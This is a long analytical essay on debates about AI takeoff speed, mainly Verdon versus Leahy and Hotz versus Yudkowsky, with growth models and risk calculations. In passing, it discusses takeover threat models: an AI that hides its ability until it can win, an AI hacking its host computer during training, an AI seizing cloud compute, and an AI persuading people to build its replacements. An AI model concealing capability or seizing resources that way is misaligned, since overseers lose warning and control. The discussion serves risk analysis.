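Foom was the opening subject. In the Doom Debates chapter list, "Litigating FOOM" starts at 4:15 and "Defining the Recursive Feedback Loop" runs from 6:18 to 15:05. Verdon doesn't appear until 1:12:40, almost an hour after those chapters end, so Shapira was presumably defining the loop with other accelerationists. Verdon's anonymous co-founder, Bayeslord, appears shortly before him, at 1:03:46, in a chapter called "Why Speed Doesn't Matter". The title doesn't show who made that claim, which could come from an accelerationist or from someone who agreed with Yudkowsky that AI can be fatal without foom.

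Several later chapters, about 43 minutes in total, cover possible limits on self-improvement. One is about algorithms and hardware constraints, another is about a script that bootstraps intelligence, and another is about a ten-megabyte AI virus. The longest, at 18 minutes, is about real-world delays and AI companies' caps on how many requests a customer can send.

Verdon may have argued that hardware or delays would prevent foom, but the chapter titles don't link him to that argument. It's safer to connect him with the chapter on chaos theory and the limits of prediction, since he made an argument on that subject a few months later.

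His earlier debate that March is even less useful. The chapters that Moment of Zen lists from 23 minutes onwards include "Equanimity amidst the singularity" and one on whether people are now in the position of Neanderthals before humans, but none has foom or takeoff in its title. The Neanderthal comparison is mainly about a capability gap. Neanderthals still died out even though the process took thousands of years, which is slow by any standard in the takeoff debate.

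### "One big exponential"

Verdon spoke about takeoff speed to the podcaster Lex Fridman. Mollman (2023) covered the interview on 30 December in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*. Verdon said during the interview that OpenAI had nearly collapsed a couple of weeks before, so he and Fridman probably recorded it in early December.

Fridman asked Verdon whether one company might make a big leap in AI, keep its methods secret and run away with the market, a lead he called "takeoff". Verdon replied, "I don't know if I believe in fast takeoff" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, 42:35). He added that he didn't think there would be a hyperbolic singularity, which he correctly described as growth that reaches its end point in a finite time. He expected "just one big exponential", similar to Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a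 chip doubled regularly for decades.

So Verdon expressed doubt about a fast takeoff and rejected hyperbolic growth somewhat more firmly. But Yudkowsky had already agreed with Hotz that AI progress wouldn't be strictly hyperbolic, and he still expected foom. To rule out foom, Verdon also needed to reject fast exponential growth, but he didn't give a doubling time. If he meant that AI would keep to the pace of Moore's law, doubling every eighteen months, it would take about 15 years to become a thousand times as capable. If he meant only that the curve would have the same shape, the doubling time could be a month, and it would take ten months.

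Verdon did explain why he expected an exponential. Successful AI adds value to society, which then puts more people, resources and intelligence into AI research, and this leads to more success. Let A be how advanced AI is. If resources grow in proportion to A, and progress is proportional to resources, then

dA/dt = kA

where k is a constant. This is exponential growth, as Verdon said. But suppose that better AI also makes each researcher more productive, again in proportion to A. Progress then depends on A twice, once through the amount of research and once through its productivity:

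dA/dt = kA²

This is hyperbolic growth. If A starts at 1 and k is about 0.35 a year, the exponential version doubles every two years and takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. The hyperbolic version starts at the same rate but grows a thousandfold in under three years, and would reach infinity about a day later. Even if growth stopped following the curve before then, it could leave people no time to respond.

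Verdon's explanation can be read two ways, because he included "more intelligence" among the things going into research. If he meant only more human scientists, the exponential makes sense. If he also meant AI, he was describing a form of recursive self-improvement, and needed something to offset the extra productivity to keep growth exponential. The usual candidate is that discoveries become harder to make as a field advances. If they become harder in proportion to A, growth is exponential again. He may have had this in mind, but he didn't mention it in that answer.

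### Data, search and physics

In March 2023, Verdon discussed limits on AI with the investor Marc Andreessen in a session on X. The transcript from diyhpl.us has gaps and typing errors, so the wording may not be exact. Verdon said that companies would run out of internet text to train on, that scaling couldn't continue forever without data, and that data centres would eventually need nuclear power. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem as a reason no single model could be best at everything.

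These limits could slow self-improvement, particularly if each new system needed new human writing. But Verdon was explaining why AI would spread from a few large companies to many smaller ones with their own data, not discussing self-improvement. A shortage of text also wouldn't stop an AI from finding better algorithms, or from generating its own practice material as AlphaGo Zero did by playing against itself.

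The no-free-lunch theorem is a weak argument against either foom or superintelligence. It says that all search methods perform equally well when their results are averaged over every possible problem. Most of those problems are pure noise, so earlier results don't help predict later ones. The real world has patterns, so one system can be better than another at every task people care about. The theorem also applies to humans, who are still better than chimpanzees at designing aircraft.

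In the same session Verdon described AI research as a search through possible designs that goes better when more people take part. He thought millions of developers would beat 200 researchers in San Francisco, and that open development would improve AI faster than large companies could. He told Fridman much the same in December. If adding searchers does speed up progress, AI that could do research would speed it up enormously, because a company could add searchers by running more copies. In both conversations Verdon was talking about people, and he didn't extend the idea to AI researchers.

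He also appealed to physics. Nine days after posting the Andreessen transcript, diyhpl.us posted *grimes v. e/acc* (2023), the transcript of a conversation with the musician Grimes. In it, Verdon says that people with little technical background are writing down futures that they find plausible but that conflict with the laws of physics. He compares this with the fear that the first atomic bomb might set the sky on fire, and says the scientists "did the math" and settled that question.

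This is a good standard, and it applies to foom. The bomb's designers calculated that a fusion reaction in air would lose energy faster than it released it, so the reaction would die out. Verdon didn't offer Grimes an equivalent calculation for foom, of whether each improvement to an AI leads to a larger or smaller one.

The physics he explained to Fridman doesn't settle takeoff speed either. Verdon follows the MIT physicist Jeremy England's theory that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture energy and give it off as heat, and that life is one result. Verdon concluded that civilisation tends to grow. Even if that's right, the growth could be fast or slow. An AI that improved itself in a week and then captured most of the sun's energy would fit the theory at least as well as steady economic growth would.

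Fridman asked Verdon for his probability that AI would kill all or most people, but Verdon declined to give one. He said that small uncertainties in a complex system grow exponentially, as they do in weather forecasts, so nobody can predict the future in much detail. He also thought evolution had biased people towards imagining frightening futures. Both points are reasonable, but they would also apply to any confident claim that foom won't happen. Verdon could reply that he was predicting only the broad shape of growth, which is often easier than predicting details. Yudkowsky had defended his own forecast to Hotz in the same way.

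### Would he have accepted it?

Verdon told Fridman that he wanted to prevent at least one kind of runaway, in which a market leader "just dominates everything and runs away". His priority was to keep AI developers nearly equal, with open-source systems close behind the leading companies. Fridman objected that general AI, like nuclear weapons, might be too hard to engineer in a basement, and that it was possible only one player would be able to build it. "That's what we're trying to avoid," Verdon answered. He thought the supply of hardware depended on too few companies, and said he was trying to develop other ways of building AI into physical devices.

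Verdon wouldn't need his remedy if he thought a runaway leader was impossible. But he meant a company outrunning its competitors, which can happen without an AI that improves itself. His remedy also works much better if AI improves slowly, because open-source systems a few months behind the leader are then only slightly less capable.

Verdon's enthusiasm for acceleration doesn't imply that he would accept foom, in which a single AI might overtake civilisation in a month. He used "acceleration" to mean the growth of the whole economy and its technology, which he called the "techno-capital machine" and regarded as a kind of intelligence in itself. Even the phrase "intelligence explosion", which Andreessen used in their session while summarising the philosopher Nick Land, referred to several centuries of science and markets.

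Verdon told Grimes that he wanted AI to be aligned and to work for people. He said accelerationists were probably more in favour of alignment than many of the people predicting doom, who he thought had given up on it. A commenter under *based beff jezos and the accelerationists* reports second-hand that Verdon also didn't expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness in it would be worth less. That is a reason to dislike extinction, but it makes extinction less likely only if something steers the world towards what is valuable. The commenter thought accelerationists trusted markets to do this.

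The remark also doesn't cover a world of conscious AIs and no people, which might contain more consciousness than this one. Fridman raised that possibility when he asked whether Verdon was afraid AI would replace humans. Verdon said people might "dilute" themselves among many AI workers, but would probably augment themselves with AI and live alongside entirely non-biological AIs. He didn't say he would be content for people to disappear.

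Fridman later worried that AI could grow too quickly for people to anticipate its consequences, and that the damage could be very large. Verdon replied, "The scale of the upside," and said people had to choose between developing these technologies, with unimaginable benefits, and giving up those benefits altogether. When Fridman asked whether there was a middle ground, Verdon said the market would be cautious, because nobody puts money into things that harm them.

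Verdon had said that people run the AIs that are useful to them and stop running the others, much as they once turned wolves into dogs. He expected customers to want reliable AIs because whoever deploys an AI is liable for what it does. Fridman pointed out that markets contain manipulation and that buyers often lack information, and Verdon said this was why people needed free speech and free information.

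All of these safeguards take time. People bred dogs over thousands of years, choosing among the animals in each generation. Courts can hold a company liable only if they survive the damage it causes, and customers can avoid a dangerous product only once they know it's dangerous. In a takeoff that lasted a month, people might never get the chance to reject a bad system. Verdon's confidence therefore depended on a slow takeoff about as much as Hotz's did, although he spent much less time arguing for one.

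## How much did the Verdon–Leahy debate turn on takeoff speed?

Verdon and Leahy don't seem to have argued openly about foom. Near the end, they argued about whether it was too early to act on the dangers of AI. The answer depends heavily on how much warning people will get, but neither man seems to have said how much he expected.

The records consulted here contain no claim by either man about how fast AI will improve itself. They are Machine Learning Street Talk's chapter list, the notes a viewer took while watching (*My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*), and passages from a machine transcript, nearly all Leahy's words, that a commenter posted under those notes. They cover only a small part of the debate, so a full transcript might include a short exchange about speed. A long exchange would probably show up in at least one of them. In Verdon's earlier debate with Shapira,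 for example, the opening chapter in Doom Debates' list is titled "Litigating FOOM".

### What filled the time

The table groups the podcast's chapters by subject, from the start of the debate to the closing reflections.

| Subject of the chapters | Minutes | Share of the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions, regulation and competition | 42 | 27% |
| Growth, morality and other values | 38 | 24% |
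| Banning technologies, including leaded petrol | 24 | 15% |
| War, F-16 designs, offence and defence | 21 | 13% |
| The false vacuum, aliens and tolerance for risk | 10 | 7% |
| Existential risks and future planning | 9 | 6% |
| What Leahy would do | 7 | 4% |
| AI discussion | 5 | 3% |
| Opening | 2 | 1% |

Takeoff speed would fit best under "AI discussion" or "Existential Risks and Future Planning", which together last 14 minutes, or 9 per cent of the debate. It probably took up less time than that. The viewer thought the argument about when to act contained only five to ten minutes of real discussion before it turned into yelling. That discussion, 3 to 6 per cent of the debate, was about warning time, with no recorded mention of self-improvement.

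Chapter titles are only a rough guide because speakers return to a subject after its chapter ends. The viewer heard Leahy bring up the false vacuum again at about 1:33, nearly an hour after the chapter on it. He also asked about AI that could design fighter aircraft, probably in the chapter on F-16s, so they spent more time on AI than the five-minute "AI discussion" chapter. The chapter on institutions and regulation lasts 36 minutes and could cover many subjects.

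Still, the titles can't have left out much discussion of takeoff speed. Even a tenth of the debate would be 16 minutes, and the viewer who kept complaining that Verdon and Leahy wouldn't talk about AI risk would surely have noticed a discussion that long.

### Why Leahy asked about other things

Leahy later explained his questions in a post that a commenter quotes under *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*. Before arguing about whether X is true, he likes to ask an opponent whether Y would follow if it were. His example was asking whether, if AI were dangerous, the opponent would agree that companies shouldn't release it openly. If the opponent says no, as more than one had, he sees no point in arguing about the danger, because winning that argument wouldn't change the opponent's mind about open release.

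This way of looking for cruxes would have worked well for takeoff speed. Leahy could have asked Verdon whether he would want restrictions now if AI were going to go from human ability to superintelligence in a month, and whether he would want them if that were going to take twenty years. Different answers would have shown that speed was a crux for Verdon, who had told Fridman in December 2023 that he doubted a fast takeoff. The available records don't show Leahy asking either question.

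The method also takes a long time when the opponent won't answer. Leahy opened by asking whether any technology should be banned, and the chapter on that question lasts more than 15 minutes. The viewer thought Verdon took about ten minutes to respond, and the only concrete thing the viewer had heard after an hour was that banning some technologies might be right. Leahy complained afterwards that an opponent who needs twenty minutes to answer a yes-or-no question can stall until time runs out.

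Another, simpler reason was that AI wasn't Leahy's main concern. "The main thing I care about is technology in general," he told Verdon. He said AI was only the most pressing example, and that if he had been born fifty years earlier he would have worried about nuclear weapons. He asked Verdon to forget AI for a moment and consider whether people would ever develop a technology so powerful that one mistake with it would kill everyone. Foom is a claim about AI in particular, so it had no obvious place in that question.

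The viewer and the commenter disagreed about whether this was a legitimate way to argue. The viewer wanted the two men to get to AI safety. The commenter said they had been discussing it all along, because Leahy's examples were versions of a Bostrom thought experiment that compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are harmless or do both good and harm, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Leahy's own words support the commenter's account. But the viewer was right that Verdon could accept everything Leahy said about black balls and still deny that AI is one.

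### The false vacuum

Leahy's starkest example was a method for collapsing the false vacuum. Physicists don't know whether empty space is in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a bubble of lower-energy space could in principle form and expand at almost the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Leahy asked what people should do if somebody discovered how to start such a bubble, and whether they should hide the discovery.

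Nobody would see the bubble coming, because light from it would arrive only an instant before the bubble did. There would be no second attempt either, so people would have to prevent the disaster before the first experiment. Someone as committed to building things as Verdon could agree to that without changing his mind about AI.

To apply the same reasoning to AI, Leahy needed a reason to think that AI would also give people no useful warning and no second chance. Foom would be one such reason, and an AI that hid its ability until it could win, which was Yudkowsky's answer to Hotz, would be another. The example therefore assumed the kind of disaster that Hotz had spent much of his own debate denying. If AI causes twenty years of visible trouble first, it is much more like leaded petrol, the subject of the previous chapter, than like the collapse of the vacuum.

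Leaded petrol is a useful example of how fast people respond to slow dangers. Companies began selling it in the 1920s, when some doctors were already warning against it. The United States started to phase it out in the 1970s, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. The chapter title doesn't show which man brought it up or what he concluded. Verdon could argue that people eventually corrected the mistake without stopping the car industry's growth, and Leahy could reply that this took most of a century and that people survived the delay only because lead poisoning harms them without wiping them out.

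Verdon answered Leahy's false vacuum example in a two-minute chapter about the possibility of dangerous aliens. He presumably meant that a civilisation can also die because it lacks a powerful technology when it needs one. That is a fair point against anyone who counts only the risks of building things. Both examples involve a danger that might come without warning, which would favour preparing in advance.

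### The F-16

Leahy next asked whether the designs of the F-16 fighter jet should be open-source. He pressed Verdon for an answer and, according to the viewer, later said he was only probing Verdon's intuitions. Leahy then asked whether an AI that could design an F-16 should be open-source.

Even the commenter who defended Leahy didn't think F-16s were a great example. A country that downloaded the designs would still need factories, special alloys, engines and trained pilots, and its neighbours would have years to notice. Another commenter said that machine guns are dangerous, but governments can buy a hundred for every one that a private person gets. This commenter thought a virus that spread for a long time before it killed was a better candidate for a black ball, because making one might be cheap while treating each patient would take hospitals enormous effort.

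An AI that can design an F-16 is a harder case, since someone could ask it to design the virus instead. Waiting to restrict it is also risky, because nobody can reliably recall a model once people have downloaded it, whereas a government can ground an aircraft and a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. If the downloaded model turns out to be dangerous, people can only defend themselves against it. A slow takeoff gives them more time to build defences, but they still can't undo the release. Someone who thinks it is too early to restrict AI companies in general might therefore still want to restrict the open release of their most capable systems.

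Verdon could reply that secrecy also carries an irreversible risk, the runaway market leader he had told Fridman he wanted to prevent. If takeoff is fast, a secret system could give its owner an unbeatable lead before anybody else knew about it. Speed would increase the harm from too much secrecy as well as too little, which may be why the F-16 questions didn't lead to agreement.

### Would Verdon want a brake?

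Verdon and Leahy spent almost a quarter of the debate on growth, morality and values. Verdon's views on these subjects affect whether he would want to slow AI's improvement, though they have little to do with how fast it will happen. Someone who valued growth above everything else might welcome foom, but someone who also valued human lives would want enough warning to protect them.

To find out which description fitted Verdon, Leahy asked what growth was for and took the answer to its extreme. When Verdon said that his movement was about maximising free energy, the energy available to do work, Leahy asked whether it should then want to collapse the false vacuum. The viewer called this bad faith. One commenter thought the question was fair, because Verdon had based his philosophy on a result in physics, the Crooks fluctuation theorem, and physical laws still apply when their consequences seem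 unreasonable.

The theorem compares how likely a process is to run forwards with how likely it is to run in reverse:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^σ

where σ is the entropy the process produces, in suitable units. A process that produces ten units is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. This describes what tends to happen, and it says nothing about whether anyone should want it. Another commenter pointed out that Verdon had also spoken loosely, because his writings are about using up free energy as fast as possible. That version makes Leahy's question more awkward, since a collapsing vacuum would use up a great deal.

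Leahy accused Verdon several times of confusing what is with what ought to be. In one exchange, Leahy said that he valued friendship, and Verdon answered that evolution had hard-coded it into people. The viewer didn't think Verdon had confused the two. But if Verdon meant his answer as a reason to put growth first, Leahy was right, because evolution may explain why people value friendship without giving them a reason to stop valuing it.

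The viewer's better objection was that any goal looks monstrous when pushed far enough. A person who wanted only to stop AI progress, for instance, should welcome human extinction, because that would stop it. The commenter replied that Leahy wanted to stop AI for the sake of other things, whereas Verdon had presented growth as the good itself. *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy* notes, however, that Verdon briefly but clearly admitted at least once that he valued things other than growth and free energy for their own sake. If so, he had a reason to want a brake, and he and Leahy could have discussed when to use it.

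### Rolling the dice

They reached that subject after about two hours and 40 minutes. Leahy said he wasn't claiming to know that a particular thing would go wrong "on this date". He argued that people who keep rolling dice, with no plan to stop or to remove the bad faces, will eventually roll death.

If each roll has a probability p of catastrophe and the rolls are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe in n rolls is

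1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 1 per cent risk on each roll, the chance of catastrophe is about 10 per cent after ten rolls and 63 per cent after a hundred, and it approaches certainty as people keep rolling. A smaller risk only delays this. At 0.1 per cent a roll, the chance reaches 63 per cent after a thousand rolls.

The formula has no term for speed. The number n counts rolls, and a roll could be a year, a new AI system or a single experiment. A hundred rolls carry the same total risk whether they take a century or an afternoon. Leahy said much the same in the machine transcript, where he allowed that things might go well "for a thousand years" before civilisation failed, so the argument doesn't depend on foom.

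Leahy also told Verdon that the world isn't ergodic. In an ergodic process, one player's average result over a long time matches the average across many players. Suppose a gambler doubles his money each time he rolls a one to five, but is killed if he rolls a six. After ten rolls, the average wealth of all the gamblers who started, counting the dead as having nothing, is about 165 times the original stake, but only 16 per cent are alive. Someone who looked only at growth would recommend the game, even though anyone who kept playing would eventually die.

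One commenter gave the best case for continuing to develop technology. It has brought large net benefits since the start of the industrial revolution, and nobody has yet invented one that destroys civilisation, so people who want to stop should have to prove that such a technology is possible. This record is evidence, but it can't rule out the risks that worried Leahy. If the risk of catastrophe had been 0.3 per cent a year, people would have had nearly an even chance of getting through the past 250 years unharmed, yet the same annual risk gives a 26 per cent chance of catastrophe over the next hundred. For most of those 250 years, nobody had a weapon capable of destroying civilisation. Leahy mentioned two occasions in the Cold War when, he said, a single person prevented the firing of a nuclear weapon.

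The viewer objected instead to Leahy's assumption that the alternative to his position was to push technology forward for ever, whatever happened. The viewer thought nobody believed that. This is a good objection to calling catastrophe certain. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves after every roll of the die, the total risk stays under 2 per cent however long people play. Leahy had allowed for this when he spoke of removing the bad faces.

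But making the dice safer takes time, so speed still matters. Suppose that researchers need two years to halve the risk. If people roll once a year, they roll twice at each level of risk, and the total chance of catastrophe is just under 4 per cent. If they roll once a day, they roll 730 times before the first improvement, and the chance of catastrophe by then is over 99.9 per cent. The two cases differ only in how many rolls people make while the researchers are working.

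Verdon could also argue that people need to risk new inventions only until they are safe. The commenter who defended technology's record suggested this might mean until they have colonies away from Earth. If they need 50 inventions to get there, each with a 1 per cent risk, the total risk is about 40 per cent at any pace. Hurrying would leave less time for an asteroid or a war to kill them first, but waiting would give them time to make the inventions safer. Colonies wouldn't offer much protection from a collapsing vacuum, though, and perhaps not from a superintelligence that could follow people into space.

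### "Far too early"

According to the viewer's notes, Leahy then said that people needed to make policy and improve their institutions. Verdon replied that they should, but that "right now it's far too early". Leahy asked, "So when is the right time? When do we know?" Verdon said only that he didn't think it was now. Leahy began to yell that Verdon had no plan, and the conversation moved on to a rocket's flight path and the Neanderthals.

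This was the closest they came to arguing about takeoff speed. "Too early" is safe only if warning time is longer than response time:

W > R

Takeoff speed strongly affects the warning time, W, as the doubling-time model showed for Hotz and Yudkowsky. The response time, R, depends partly on how quickly governments can agree, write rules and enforce them.

In answering "not now," Verdon didn't name a sign that would change his mind or explain why people would still have time to act after they saw it. He could have done both without giving a date. Leahy could have said how long he thought people would need and why he expected less warning than that.

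The viewer thought that asking when the right time would be was one of the worst arguments in any debate, and compared it to asking when to stop overpopulation on Mars, a problem people will deal with if it arises. Waiting is reasonable on Mars because there would be a long warning. A population of a thousand that doubled every 25 years would take about 500 years to reach a billion. One commenter replied that nobody would ignore a comet with a 10 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in a hundred years until it was about to land. Another said that AI companies were in effect already sending everybody to Mars, and that some people were asking about oxygen while others said they would work it out on arrival.

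Each comparison assumes a certain amount of warning time. Overpopulation on Mars would give people centuries. The comet would give them a known period, and they would start work early because building something to deflect it might take decades. The false vacuum would give them none. To decide which comparison fits AI, a person has to judge how fast AI will improve and how visible the danger will be, and Verdon and Leahy had discussed neither in any detail.

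The viewer did offer the kind of sign Leahy wanted. If companies trained an AI to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, and it instead hacked the computer it was running on, people would probably need to slow down and work out what had happened. This is a better answer than Verdon's because people could check whether it had happened. The sign would be enough only if the AI was still too weak to do serious harm and companies then slowed down.

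Verdon had reasons for his reluctance to act early. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's summary, he warned of over-legislation and of centralised control in present institutions. A bad rule can last for decades, and a government that controls AI may be reluctant to give up that control. Acting too soon is therefore risky even if the danger is real, and riskier if nobody yet knows what the dangerous systems will look like.

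Leahy distrusted institutions at least as much as Verdon did. "I just don't trust our institutions," he said, according to the machine transcript, adding that people might one day build ones that could handle very powerful technology but hadn't yet. Leahy concluded from this distrust that people weren't ready to develop the technology, while Verdon concluded that they shouldn't give such institutions more power over it.

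More than a quarter of the debate was about institutions, regulation and competition, and much of that time probably bore on R, though nobody said so. *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy* reports Leahy's argument that society has to set bounds on competition, and explains that people can settle their differences with words partly because the state stops them from shooting each other. Leahy illustrated the point with a remark about violence that even the commenter on his side found inappropriate. The principle seems right, but states took centuries to set those bounds, and Leahy wanted new ones for AI much sooner.

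People can also shorten R without restricting anything yet. Governments could agree in advance on which signs would count as a warning, and companies could practise shutting systems down. Suppose responding takes five years, and there is an 80 per cent chance of ten years' warning and a 20 per cent chance of six months'. Waiting would fail one time in five. If preparation cut the response to four months, waiting would succeed in both cases. Verdon had said that policy and better institutions were worth having, so he might have accepted some of this. But he also said it was too early for them, and preparation helps only if people do it before the warning comes.

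### Did Leahy assume a fast takeoff?

The sharpest argument about speed came after the debate, in the comments under *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*. A commenter who sided with Leahy said Leahy had been asking Verdon what criterion would tell him it was time to stop. If Verdon had one, Leahy could try to show that AI had already met it. If he had none, the commenter argued, Verdon would keep developing new technologies without preparing for a catastrophic one.

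The viewer replied that Leahy was assuming his conclusion by taking it for granted that people had to slow down now because AI would progress too quickly for them to do it later. The viewer expected AI to improve progressively, with "plenty of time to stop when that becomes necessary", and said the two debaters should have discussed this instead of assuming it.

The commenter was right that asking for a criterion doesn't assume fast progress. Someone who expects twenty years of warning should find it easier to name a sign than someone who expects a week, because there will be more signs to choose from and more time to recover from choosing badly. Verdon weakened his own position by failing to name one.

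The viewer was right that Leahy needed more than the question to show that people should act now. But Leahy could reach that conclusion by assuming that people respond slowly, without assuming fast progress, and most of his recorded remarks are about slow response. If institutions need thirty years to become able to handle very powerful technology, twenty years of warning is too little. A person could therefore agree with the viewer about takeoff and still think Leahy was right about policy.

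He would have had to defend that assumption too, and thirty years is only an illustration. Governments sometimes act within weeks in an emergency, as they did when Covid spread in 2020, though they didn't have to build new institutions first. The viewer's "plenty of time" also lacks an estimate of how long stopping would take.

Earlier in the exchange, the commenter had said that Leahy and Yudkowsky shared the commenter's view that the danger was probably decades away at most, and perhaps much closer. That timeline is a reason to start preparing soon, but it leaves open how much warning people would get.

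## Did any of the four change how they framed the question?

None of the four clearly changed his mind about whether foom will happen. Yudkowsky still believed in it but had stopped basing his argument on it before he debated Hotz. Hotz denied it throughout, though he gave Leahy and Yudkowsky different reasons why it mattered. Leahy thought a very fast takeoff was possible, but his argument didn't depend on one. Verdon doubted it in 2023, and there is very little evidence of his later view.

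Someone who stops mentioning a claim may still believe it. He may have found that he can reach the same conclusion without it, or that it puts audiences off. How he answers when an opponent asks about it directly is better evidence of his views than how often he brings it up.

### Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson was mainly about rapid self-improvement, according to the foreword to their book of collected posts. The book also includes a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011 and ends with *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report Yudkowsky wrote in 2013. The report's main question is how much intelligence an AI gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself. Cunningham and colleagues asked much the same question in 2026, with far more data.

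*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the 2008 debate's standing among transhumanists, who hope technology will take people beyond their present limits, to that of the Lincoln–Douglas debates. That helps explain why Hotz prepared to argue against foom fifteen years later, when it was still one of the positions Yudkowsky was best known for.

AlphaGo Zero may have been one reason Yudkowsky came to rely less on recursive self-improvement in his arguments. It surpassed human players in three days by playing against itself, without rewriting its own code or designing a successor. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, because reality had been more extreme than the position he took in his argument with Hanson. If ordinary training can make an AI surpass people that quickly, recursive self-improvement is only one way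 it could happen.

By 2021, when he debated Christiano, Yudkowsky expected a sudden end that nobody would see in the growth figures. He told Christiano that gradualist claims are often true, but not in the way people picture them. His example was the first nuclear reactor. An hour before it started, it was already almost critical, but it produced next to no power.

That example is about how suddenly the effects appear. Self-improvement could make them appear suddenly, but so could an AI that hid its ability until it was strong enough to win. Yudkowsky's argument had therefore become broader than the one he made in 2008.

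Yudkowsky told Hotz that he no longer raised self-rewriting AI because of his audience and because of what he needed for his argument. His later remarks in the same debate confirmed that his beliefs had not changed.

Hotz still had some cause for frustration. He couldn't refute a claim that Yudkowsky believed but declined to defend, and the claim may have influenced other things Yudkowsky told him. At 43:00, for instance, Yudkowsky said AI wouldn't progress slowly enough for researchers to solve alignment. If he thought so because he expected foom, he was relying on an idea he had set aside nine minutes earlier.

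Yudkowsky's position in 2025 was much the same. He denied that the argument of his book with Soares depended on a fast takeoff, and in an essay that year MIRI expected one but didn't make it a premise. So the main change in his framing came between 2013 and 2021, before he debated Hotz.

### Hotz in June 2023

In the summer that he debated Yudkowsky, Hotz told Lex Fridman that he agreed with Yudkowsky that AI will almost surely kill everyone, "but maybe for a different reason" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for George Hotz*). He soon narrowed this, saying that AI would kill "everything we call society today" but not the human species, which he said would be incredibly hard to wipe out.

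His reason was that people would use AI against each other. He thought nuclear weapons hadn't killed everyone because they are hard to use for any practical purpose. Countries at war usually want to control the other side's people and land, and a nuclear attack leaves only radioactive rubble. He expected AI to be much more tempting to use. He thought the most obvious end was that people would amuse themselves to death, watching endless video that AI had made impossible to turn off.

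This requires a very large capability gap, but not foom. Hotz said that about one humanity's worth of intelligence was making the videos people watched, and that once a hundred humanities' worth was making them, "you're done." Based on the figures in his August blog post, machines would need about 23 doublings to reach that much computing power. That would take 92 years at his four-year doubling time, but 17 if computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, as it has recently.

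Hotz also expected superintelligence to arrive long before machines could survive on their own. A bird can feed itself and reproduce without civilisation, but a robot needs chips, which take an enormously complicated factory to make. He thought that if AI destroyed society, the AIs would probably die out too.

This is a better reason to expect some delay than anything Hotz told Yudkowsky about foom. However quickly an AI became intelligent, it would still need people to run its factories and power stations until it could replace them. But the delay protects people only if the AI cares about surviving, and the AI might use the time to persuade people to build their replacements. In the debate with Yudkowsky, Hotz reduced this argument to the claim that self-replication is a pipe dream. The next day he wrote that machines were "reproducing" ten times faster than people, but he can only have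 meant that people were making more machines.

Hotz's main worry doesn't seem to have changed between June and August. He told Yudkowsky, too, that his real fear was that AIs would give people everything they had ever wanted. But his tone changed a great deal. In the June interview he expected AI to end society, while in the August post he called rapid economic growth "awesome" and didn't mention what people might do to each other with AI. The two views are compatible, since the economy could grow smoothly while people put AI to terrible uses. Taken alone, though, the interview makes him sound like a pessimist and the post makes him sound like an optimist.

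### When Hotz asked Leahy about takeoff

Hotz debated Leahy for about 90 minutes in the summer of 2023, shortly before he met Yudkowsky. Hotz opened by describing two lines on a graph. People were about equally capable in 1980 and 2020, while a 2020 laptop was vastly more powerful than an Apple II. He said the lines would cross without any step at which a machine suddenly became intelligent.

After about half an hour he asked whether Leahy expected a hard takeoff. "I don't know, but I can't rule it out," Leahy said. Leahy thought it unlikely, but saw one main way it could happen. There might be an undiscovered algorithm that would let a mobile phone run human-level AI, and it might not be especially hard to find. If an AI found it, every existing computer would become far more useful for running AI.

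They talked about software gains of 10,000-fold or a million-fold. On Hotz's timetable, in which computing power doubles every four years, a 10,000-fold gain would equal 53 years of hardware growth, and a million-fold gain would equal 80. Hotz didn't allow for such gains in his blog post, although he had discussed them with Leahy that same summer.

Hotz had two objections. The first was that, in his experience running a company, everything takes a long time. Even a wonderful new superconductor, he said, would take ten years to manufacture at scale. That is true of superconductors, but Leahy's algorithm would run on computers that people already owned, so a company might start using it within days or weeks. Hotz's second objection was that software and hardware have improved at similar speeds, for example in factoring large numbers, so a sudden million-fold gain would shock him. This objection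 is stronger because, although it doesn't rule out an unusual jump, it's a good reason to think one unlikely.

Leahy then said he didn't mainly expect a hard takeoff. He described something he would call soft, though he wasn't sure Hotz would. Human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzees' and otherwise very similar, yet people went from almost no technology to space travel quickly by evolutionary standards. He could imagine something similar happening with AI. Yudkowsky had used the same comparison to argue for a hard takeoff, so it's hard to tell from Leahy's use of "soft" how fast he expected events to move.

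Leahy returned to self-improvement later. Hotz had said that nobody would find an algorithm with a million-fold advantage, and that a tenfold one wouldn't upset the balance of power. Leahy asked him to suppose that a tenfold improvement let one small computer match John von Neumann. Its owner could buy a thousand of these computers and set them to work on a further improvement, perhaps another tenfold. Then

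10 × 1,000 × 10 = 100,000

and Hotz's harmless advantage has become a very large one. Only the last factor of ten comes from self-improvement, because the owner paid for the thousand. Whether the process would run away depends on how much the next round of research adds, which Leahy didn't discuss. But his example does show how a modest discovery could give someone with plenty of hardware a commanding lead. Hotz didn't answer it, and they moved on to what would happen if federal agents seized the computers.

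### Why foom mattered to Hotz

Hotz's reason for caring about takeoff was clearer in this debate than in the one with Yudkowsky. He wanted AI power to stay in balance. When Leahy said that somebody a hundred times smarter than Hotz would gain power, Hotz answered that such a person would get all the power they wanted, but only if nobody else was equally smart. He added that an AI a hundred times smarter, if somebody built it that day, could take over all of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service.

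With Yudkowsky he conceded only that intelligences billions of times smarter than humanity would be trouble. He had already told Leahy that a hundredfold advantage was enough, provided that one side had it and the others didn't. Whether anybody gets that far ahead depends on takeoff speed. If two developers improve their AIs at the same rate and one has a head start of L, its advantage is

2^(L/d)

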